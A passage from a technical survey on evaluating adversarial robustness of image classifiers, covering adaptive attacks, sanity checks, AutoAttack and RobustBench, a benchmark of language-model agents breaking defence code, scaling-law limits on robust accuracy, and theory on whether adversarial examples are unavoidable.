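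They see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their work on ten detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. They later regretted not making this clear, and asked other researchers not to cite the work to justify such tests.

The next step is to attack the whole defence, from the raw input to the final answer, including any filter or detector. Standard attacks are only a starting point, because their designers tuned them on other classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the team read each defence's paper and code for possible weaknesses, then wrote a loss that should lead gradient descent to an adversarial example. They chose a way to minimize that loss and used the results of each attempt to improve the next. This is hard for a defence's own developers, who have to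 switch from making it work to trying to break it.

An attack also needs tuning, since its settings can change its success rate by an order of magnitude. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Attacks on some defences have needed a million steps of gradient descent. The guidelines suggest starting from several random points and trying both untargeted attacks and targeted ones, which aim at a chosen wrong class. Targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than an untargeted attack, even though the untargeted attack should be easier because any wrong class will do.

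Researchers should not rely on the attack they used for adversarial training, because the classifier may have learned to mask its gradients against that specific attack. Running several nearly identical attacks adds little evidence of robustness.

### Ten sanity checks

An attack can fail because the defence works or because the attack itself is flawed. Sanity checks help researchers tell which, because researchers know in advance what a working attack should do in them.

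| Check | What should happen | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the budget | The attack succeeds every time, if only by turning the input into a real example of another class | Someone has applied the attack incorrectly |
| Increase the budget | The success rate never falls, because all the smaller changes are still available | The search is faulty |
| Allow very large changes | Accuracy falls to the level of random guessing | The reported accuracy is impossible, so the attack is too weak |
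| Compare an attack of many steps with one of a single step | Many steps work better | The step size is wrong or the code has a bug |
| Compare white-box attacks with black-box and transfer attacks | White-box attacks work better | The defence masks its gradients |
| Try many random changes | They find nothing that the main attack missed | The main attack needs improvement |
| Double the number of steps | The success rate stays the same | The attack stopped too early |
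| Fix the random numbers in a randomized defence | The attack succeeds | Something other than randomness is stopping the attack |
| Remove the parts that are supposed to provide robustness | The attack succeeds on the rest | Another part of the system is obstructing the attack |
| Try a new attack on a defence that others have already broken | The attack succeeds | The new attack is too weak to test anything |

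White-box attacks should succeed at least as often as black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and run the black-box attack. Thermometer encoding failed this check. When a defense fails it, Carlini and colleagues advise examining the individual inputs on which only the black-box attack succeeded to find out what they have in common.

Researchers can combine the checks on the budget by plotting accuracy against ε until accuracy reaches zero. If the curve rises or levels off above zero, the attack needs fixing. Sabre's impossible result at ε = 0.5 would have stood out on such a plot.

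A failed check is much more informative than a passed one. The guidelines warn that a useless defence could satisfy every recommendation, and that some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not satisfy them all. They advise against following the list mechanically, since each item has to make sense for the defence being tested.

### Counting the images that survive

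Suppose a researcher tries two attacks on 1,000 images. The classifier gets 620 right under attack A and 600 under attack B, but only 540 images are in both groups.

| | Right under attack B | Wrong under attack B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right under attack A** | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| **Wrong under attack A** | 60 | 320 | 380 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

A real attacker can choose whichever attack works on a given image, and so can fool the classifier on 460 images. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 54%, rather than the 60% that remained under the stronger attack. If s(a, x) is 1 when the classifier gets image x right under attack a and 0 when it gets it wrong, then for n images

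robust accuracy ≤ (1/n) · Σₓ minₐ s(a, x)

The researcher has to keep the result for each image and take the minimum across attacks before averaging over the images. Nobody can recover the 54% from the two totals, because they are consistent with anywhere from 220 to 600 images surviving both attacks. According to Carlini and colleagues, accuracy under the most effective single attack is often close to the combined figure in practice, but they still recommend reporting the combined figure. Reporting it also avoids unhelpful conclusions such as "defence 1 is better against attack A and defence 2 against attack B".

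Finally, researchers should release their code and the exact trained model they tested, with a simple script that runs the whole defence on an input. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the ICLR defences as attacking them. According to the guidelines, other people should still repeat the evaluations even if every developer follows all this advice. In 2019, about one paper re-evaluated defences for every ten that proposed them.

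### AutoAttack

Some researchers tried to follow the guidelines and still misjudged how robust their defences were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to the lack of a reliable test that worked without being adjusted to each new defence. They created one called AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts a defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds.

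**APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that maximizes cross-entropy (CE), the usual training loss, and adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

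**Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. (Logits are a network's scores before the softmax.) In its untargeted form, the loss is

DLR = − (z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the others score 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The cross-entropy gradient, by contrast, would round to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. AutoAttack aims this search at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

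**Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the most damaging change within the budget. It also tries nine target classes.

**Square Attack** is a black-box attack that makes random changes to an image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. It uses only the classifier's scores, so masking the gradients does not stop it. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

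Croce and Hein fixed the settings of the attacks in AutoAttack for all classifiers and datasets, so the person running the test does not choose them. That person is often the developer of the defence, who could weaken an ordinary attack by choosing a poor step size or too few steps.

Using four different attacks matters because any one of them can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under APGD-DLR or FAB. Against another defence, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20%.

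Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for 8. In the worst case, a reported robust accuracy of 64% fell to zero. For the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack that required far more computation, with 180 restarts. A modified AutoAttack also gave lower figures than reported for all nine randomized classifiers tested, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

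The corrections were smaller for many adversarially trained classifiers. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, fell from 47% to 44%. AutoAttack was therefore good at separating defences with some real robustness from those with almost none. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

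### RobustBench and its limits

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described it in *RobustBench* (2021), it held more than 120 evaluations. The organizers run the test themselves, with fixed perturbation budgets such as 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. This gives the worst case across the four attacks for each image without wasting computation.

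Croce and colleagues accept an entry only if its gradients are not generally zero, it gives the same answer each time it sees the same input, and it does not run an optimization loop while classifying. These rules exclude many defences that mask their gradients, including several of the broken ICLR defences. The rules could also exclude a good defence, but Croce and colleagues chose to test fewer classifiers so that the test would be reliable. They promised to relax the rules if someone finds a standard test that works for the excluded types.

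If developers keep adjusting a defence until it survives a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack, or keep only the ideas that happen to survive, the score will overstate the defence's robustness to other attacks. The multi-resolution ensemble did far better under AutoAttack than under an attack designed for that ensemble, though not necessarily for this reason. New general-purpose attacks can also make old scores look too high. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites one that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended classifiers.

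Croce and colleagues foresaw this and invited other researchers to submit adaptive attacks on the classifiers in the leaderboard. A separate column shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks, since a black-box attack should find little that they missed. AutoAttack reduced one defence's accuracy from a published 52.4% to 18.5%, and Square Attack caused more than 10 points of the drop. When the organizers ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.4%.

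This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on people volunteering their time. Croce and colleagues note that an earlier website, RobustML, relied on submitted evaluations and did not receive enough. The warning can also miss a flawed defence that defeats all four of AutoAttack's components, because it only compares them with one another. The entry rules give some extra protection, and would have kept out the multi-resolution ensemble because of its random noise. However, they do not stop developers of excluded defences from quoting AutoAttack results in their papers.

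A RobustBench score is therefore best read as an upper bound on robustness, which a stronger attack may lower. Croce and colleagues also say that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, since real attackers may not stay within the benchmark's perturbation budgets.

### Tools for finding failed attacks

Some of the sanity checks can run automatically. In 2022 Maura Pintor and colleagues published *Indicators of Attack Failure*, which proposes measurements for detecting when an attack has probably gone wrong. For example, many attack programs return the last point they reached, even if they passed a better one earlier. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) calls such indicators passive. A more active check is to alter the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists and see whether the attack finds it, as Zhang and colleagues did with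 the multi-resolution ensemble.

The choice of software matters as well. Cinà, Rony and colleagues, in *AttackBench*, published in 2025, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier per image. They plotted accuracy against the size of the change for each attack, and drew a reference curve from the smallest successful change that any attack had found for each image. An attack's score, which they call its optimality, is

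(R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the reference curve)

where R is the clean accuracy multiplied by the ε at which the reference curve reaches zero. If R is 0.9 and the areas are 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result for every image.

One version of the APGD attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its original code and 26% in a widely used library. By default, the library started the search from five random points instead of one, which used up the computing allowance before the attack could look for smaller changes to the images. More restarts usually help, so this result depends partly on the allowance. Still, a developer who used the library with a similar allowance would have unknowingly made the defence look stronger than it was. Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors in attack code, some of which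 cause crashes.

No single attack scored 100%, so combining attacks should help. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea and criticises AutoAttack for testing one budget at a time, not indicating how far its result is from the worst case, and not letting users choose how much computation to spend. The paper's method starts with a large pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful change. It then builds a combination step by step, each time giving more queries to the attack that brings the largest improvement per added query.

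They tested these combinations on 13 defences that they had not used to build the combinations. In ℓ2, the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In ℓ1, it needed 12,000 queries to match or beat AutoAttack on all 13, and in ℓ∞ it matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10. The comparison uses the optimality score, which covers changes of all sizes, so it probably favours attacks designed to find the smallest change.

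Their criticism of using a single budget is convincing regardless of which attack is better. When they varied ε, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, so a ranking at ε = 0.5 does not establish which classifier will be best at 0.25 or 1. The reference curve is only as good as the attacks in the pool. If a defence defeats all of them, a combination can match the curve perfectly and still be far from the true worst case. These combinations could also become targets, as AutoAttack did.

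In April 2026, Talluri, an independent researcher, automated more of the process with AUTO-ART. It first checks for gradient masking and estimates robustness from how well a network separates the classes internally. This estimate is about 30 times faster than running attacks. AUTO-ART then chooses from more than 50 attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged for gradient masking had it, but this is a precision figure and does not measure how many cases it missed. The quick estimate ranks classifiers much as AutoAttack does, so it would share some of AutoAttack's mistakes. The study behind the estimate also used only convolutional networks.

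AUTO-ART also reports the worst result over several kinds of change, including different norms and rotations. On leading classifiers, the average result was 23.5 points higher than the worst. A defender who does not know which kind of change an attacker will choose should look at the worst result.

### Can language models break defences?

None of these tools replaces a person who reads the code and designs an attack for a particular defence. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model can do this job. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers and added 24 from an online course, which implement similar defences in short, clear code written for students. The model receives the code, a working example of how to run the classifier, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images, using any method. An attack succeeds if the classifier's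 accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on the unaltered images.

Their agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files, goes through four steps:

1. Write a function that runs the defended classifier on an image.
2. Make the function differentiable, replacing any steps that hide the gradient.
3. Take a single step along the gradient to check that it points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to an attack of many steps, such as PGD.

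The final version of the paper, from July 2025, reports much better results on the exercises than on research code.

| Attacker | Date of result | Exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

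Anthropic's language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore conclude that skill at exercises is a poor guide to skill at the real task.

The exercises come from the same field and need the same kinds of attack, so most of the gap probably comes from the code. In research code, the weak point can be hidden among a thousand irrelevant lines. The results from March 2025 support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to complete the first step for 20 of the 51 research defences, before it had to deal with any gradients. It made 22 differentiable, took a useful single step on 13 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it.

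Old software only partly explains the gap. Without those 16 defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on research code would have been 31%, still well below its 54% on the exercises. The models never found a way around a gradient that existed but pointed in a useless direction, which experts had to do to break most of the defences in the previous section.

Coding agents have become much better since July 2025, so 37% is probably well below what the best systems could do by late 2026. In March 2025, attacking one defence already cost only $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model. At that price, a conference could have an agent attack every submitted defence, provided that the authors supplied working code.

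A referee could easily check a successful attack from such an agent, but a failed attack would be little evidence that the defence is robust unless the agent had often broken similar defences that experts had already broken. Some published attacks may be in the models' training data, so recent defences would be a better test of the agent. In the March 2025 experiments, though, even giving the models the paper that described a successful attack did not help them much.

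## How robust have trained classifiers become, and at what cost?

Adversarial training has held up far better under these tests than the defences that hid their gradients. On CIFAR-10, against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, the 2017 classifier of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists a 2019 classifier at 59.5%, and the best one of 2023 reached about 71%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

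*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a classifier called MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. MeanSparse takes the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues and flattens small variations in its internal values. But RobustBench also records an adaptive attack, using BPDA, that cut MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. The leaderboard therefore ranks the original network first.

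*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. The network is a standard vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and it has no unusual step that might mask gradients. It is not among the leaderboard's top entries, so it may not have faced the same scrutiny.

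In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image and then smooth it before an adversarially trained network classifies it. For a small network, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.3% to 67.2%. Accuracy was only 62.4% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise, so about half of the apparent gain came from randomness interfering with the attack.

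ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, and its usual budget is 4/255. The best classifier in VanillaBench reaches 62.1% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported 71.0%, with 83.9% clean accuracy, but VanillaBench leaves that classifier out because it covers only those on RobustBench.

### More images, larger networks

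On CIFAR-10, much of the progress came from synthetic images made by diffusion models, which many image generators use. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while keeping the rest of the training the same. Raising that share from zero to 90% increased their network's accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4% on clean images and from 56.9% to 73.8% under a 40-step PGD attack.

Wang and colleagues varied the size of the network and the training data on ImageNet. The robust accuracies below are against a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

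| Network | Largest image collection used | Training compute (first row = 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

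The huge network was hardly more robust than the large one until it was trained on a larger set of images. The two "large" rows with equal compute show that more varied images help on their own, since both networks processed the same number of images in training. The last two rows change several things at once, so we can't use them to separate the effects of data, size and compute.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each update of adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary update. Wang and colleagues reduced compute by training mostly on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finishing briefly at full size with three steps. Their largest network still needed about 12 times the compute of the previous best, compared with about 250 times without these reductions.

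*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes to the training scheme and the architecture, mainly its first layers, significantly improved robustness.

### What the robustness costs on ordinary images

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy but rarely compare it with an ordinary classifier's. Bunzel did so for 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, subtracting an ordinary classifier's accuracy from each one's clean accuracy. The average difference, given in the table in percentage points, depends heavily on the choice of ordinary classifier.

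| Test | Robust classifiers | Against the best ordinary classifier | Against the median ordinary classifier | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

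The first comparison is the relevant one for a company choosing a classifier, because it could install the best ordinary one instead. The last column is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, because the first comparison also includes the effects of better architectures and sometimes of extra training data. Bunzel also compared each classifier with the best ordinary one available in its year of publication. The results were nearly the same, since ordinary classifiers had already reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10 in 2019.

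Even the matched comparisons are imperfect. Bunzel found no published accuracy for many of the architectures and used that of a related architecture for 94 of the 184 matches. The ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections, while many robust classifiers were trained with millions of extra images, so the comparison may understate the accuracy lost to robust training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a cleaner experiment, in which the same three architectures were trained on ImageNet with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points.

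The averages also include many old classifiers. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are 5.9 points behind the best ordinary one, but on CIFAR-100 the gap is still 21.2 points. On ImageNet, no robust classifier in VanillaBench reaches the ordinary classifiers' median of 82.6%. Wang and colleagues' network exceeds that median, with 83.9%, but is still 7.1 points below the best ordinary classifier.

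Under Goodfellow's rule for choosing between classifiers, whether a robust network is preferable depends heavily on the ordinary classifier it is compared with. Suppose an attacker can always fool the ordinary classifier. If that classifier is right on 99.5% of unaltered images, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues is preferable only when attackers are present at least 7.3% of the time. If it is right on 95.34%, the figure Bunzel uses for several large architectures, the threshold is 2.2%.

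### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more compute could take adversarial training. They trained eight sizes of a standard network, WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. One has the form

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

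where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they become. Poorer synthetic images raise both B and E.

Under this law, N and D should grow at nearly the same rate when the synthetic images are good. With 100 times the compute, the network should be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger. Earlier researchers had used networks too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, using the same training compute, and gained almost a percentage point of robust accuracy.

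The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the compute used for the 73.71% result. The prediction is uncertain because it extends so far beyond the data, and it applies only to WideResNets trained with 2024 methods. Wu and colleagues' transformer suggests that other architectures may follow a different curve.

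### Images that people also get wrong

To check whether the ceiling was real, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network. Three members of the team labeled the altered images, and on average they got about 64% right. If people would also label the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

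An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelers gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most labelers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had drawn something that looked like another class. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore not a sensible goal. To reach 100%, a classifier would have to keep labeling an image "horse" after the attack had turned the horse into something else, the error that Tramèr and colleagues produced with handwritten digits. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. People could still recognize most of the images that the network misclassified.

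The correction is biased because the team checked only the images that the network got wrong. Some of the 7,371 it got right may also have stopped looking like their original class, and if so, the benchmark wrongly counts them as successes. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is also weak evidence, because only three people labeled the images, all from the research team, and the images had been altered to fool the network rather than people.

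A similar ceiling also doesn't mean that robust classifiers sort images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) created 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. For example, one favored "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the images made for its pairings. The average had to be about 50%, because each choice agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers, but none of the four did noticeably better than the others.

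The more informative result comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training may still bring classifiers closer to human judgment. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work in which people tended to agree with the robust classifier over an ordinary one when the two differed.

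### Robust against which changes?

All these scores are for one norm and one budget. Wang and colleagues took classifiers trained only against ℓ∞ changes and also tested them against changes measured by the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all values. An earlier transformer had 56.2% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ changes, 47.9% against ℓ2 and 23.9% against ℓ1. Their largest network had 71.0%, 70.4% and 46.7%. More data and a larger network therefore also helped against changes outside the training budget, but the network still misclassified more than half of the images under ℓ1 changes. The ten CIFAR-10 classifiers for which Talluri found a large gap between average and worst results were also built to resist ℓ∞ changes.

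Attackers can also use changes that no norm budget describes well. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) focused on how a classifier copes with attacks absent from its training. They designed four new attacks for ImageNet and found that the defences of the time offered little protection. *Position* (2024), a paper on the same problem, reports a best robust accuracy of 71.6% across a set of unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10. That classifier was trained against changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. The figure is not comparable with the ℓ∞ record, although the two are close, because the attacks differ. According to the paper, most work on unforeseen attacks still concerns changes too small to notice and leaves out visible ones, such as bad weather or a sticker on an object.

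Image scores are an even poorer guide to the robustness of malware detectors. In experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, training these detectors on unrealistic adversarial examples gave them little or no protection. Training on realistic examples would be slow, because the realistic attack in those experiments took 45 seconds per file. At that rate, attacking each of a million files once would take about 17 months on a single machine, and adversarial training normally repeats its attacks throughout. Developers of malware detectors therefore cannot simply copy the method that worked for images, where an attack takes a few gradient computations.

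### What 75% means to an attacker

A robust accuracy of 75% means that the best attacks tried found no successful change for three quarters of the test images, not that the classifier stops 75% of attackers. The remaining quarter includes images that the classifier gets wrong without any change. Such images account for about 6 of the 26 percentage points by which the network of Bartoldson and colleagues falls short of 100% robust accuracy.

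An attacker who can choose which image to send needs only one that works. If the available images resemble the test images, one in four will work, so the attacker has to try four on average. With ten unrelated images, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Someone who needs a particular photograph misclassified may fail, because it may be among the three quarters that withstand attack. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can search in private and send only the image that succeeded, so the defender never sees the failed attempts.

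## Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Even the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers still get about a quarter of the test images wrong under attack. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible explanations for such failures:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. The data would suffice, but finding it takes too much computation.
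4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Only the fourth leaves much hope that better training methods would help. Theorists have proved results relevant to the other three, but mostly for artificial tasks, and it is often unclear whether photographs or programs resemble those tasks.

### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*), studied a task in which one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million test points. They then used PGD to search for errors, restricting the search to the sphere so that the true class could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance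 of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is a theorem that holds for every classifier. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier misclassifies, and n the number of dimensions.

1. Of all error regions with share μ, the one that stays farthest from the average point is a cap, the piece that a flat cut removes from the sphere. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the least surroundings for their size.
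2. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Almost all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction we call "up".
3. A cap with share μ must then start at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.
4. A typical point has a height near 0, so this is also roughly its distance from the nearest error.

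With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the distance to an error is Φ⁻¹(0.99)/√500 = 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Two random points are typically √2 ≈ 1.41 apart (*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that this is exactly the median). In 10,000 dimensions, the distance to an error would be only 0.023. Reducing the error rate increases the distance very slowly. To double it in 500 dimensions, the rate must fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

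The theorem does not imply that errors are unavoidable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that squares its internal values, which suits the task. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. It still had adversarial examples when trained on a million points, although its estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or less.

### From spheres to images

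Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images, which they treat as points in a cube with every pixel between 0 and 1. Their theorem needs one number describing each class, its highest probability density U. If a class spreads evenly over the whole cube, U = 1, and if it occupies a small part of the cube, U is large. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the proof goes as follows:

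1. The other labels cover at least half of the cube.
2. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, the points within ℓ2 distance ε of those labels fill all but a share exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) of the volume.
3. Only the remaining points are safe from attack, and the class can place at most U times their volume there.

A random image of the class is therefore either already misclassified or within ε of an error, with probability at least

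1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For images of 28 by 28 pixels of pure noise, U = 1. With ε = 1 the formula gives 99.97%, although two such images are typically 11.4 apart. The guarantee weakens as U grows. If each pixel of a class could take only half of its range, U would be 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε exceeded about 9.3, which is more than the typical distance between two images of that class (5.7). Real images are much more concentrated still, since neighboring pixels tend to have similar values. The formula is also weak for ℓ∞ changes. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, it guarantees nothing even for pure noise.

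Shafahi and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the number of pixels is not the cause of adversarial examples. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of four identical pixels quadruples the dimension. The best attack on the enlarged digits needs twice the ℓ2 distance, but the enlarged images also have twice the norm, so the perturbation is the same size relative to the image. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

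*The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) similarly concludes that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class concentrates most of its probability in a small region. The impossibility theorems no longer apply in that case, but the classes may still be too close together for a robust classifier to exist.

One version of the argument doesn't require knowing how images are distributed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) considers random noise that the researcher adds, whose distribution is known exactly. Suppose normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to each pixel value of a photograph, and a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. At least half of the copies must then lie within 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 of an image that the classifier mislabels. By comparison, the noise moves a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by about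 39. The result applies to noisy copies of real photographs, but not to the originals.

### Room between the classes

Gilmer and colleagues checked how much robustness the geometry of MNIST allows. They constructed a set that contains about 1% of the digits and is, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. A classifier that made errors only in that set would be very hard to attack. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3, so the error rate alone does not explain the network's vulnerability.

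Human vision is further evidence against the first explanation. Bubeck and colleagues point out that it seems to be a robust classifier with a low error rate, and people could still recognize most of the altered CIFAR-10 images that fooled a leading network.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between classes in four image datasets.

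| Collection | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row the distance is more than 2ε, which Yang and colleagues prove is enough for a classifier to label all these images correctly even when an attacker changes them by up to ε. If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest class. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays correct. On CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the usual ε.

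The proof is simple, but the classifier requires a list of every image that a class could contain, and nobody has such a list. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the underlying distribution. Their separation test is also easy to pass, because two photographs are at least 0.2 apart in ℓ∞ if one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, which is true of almost any two different photographs, whatever they show. The data give no sign that the classes overlap, but they do not provide a way to label a new image.

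### Does robustness have to reduce accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and consists of one strong feature and many weak ones. With 10,000 weak features, it could look like this:

- The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
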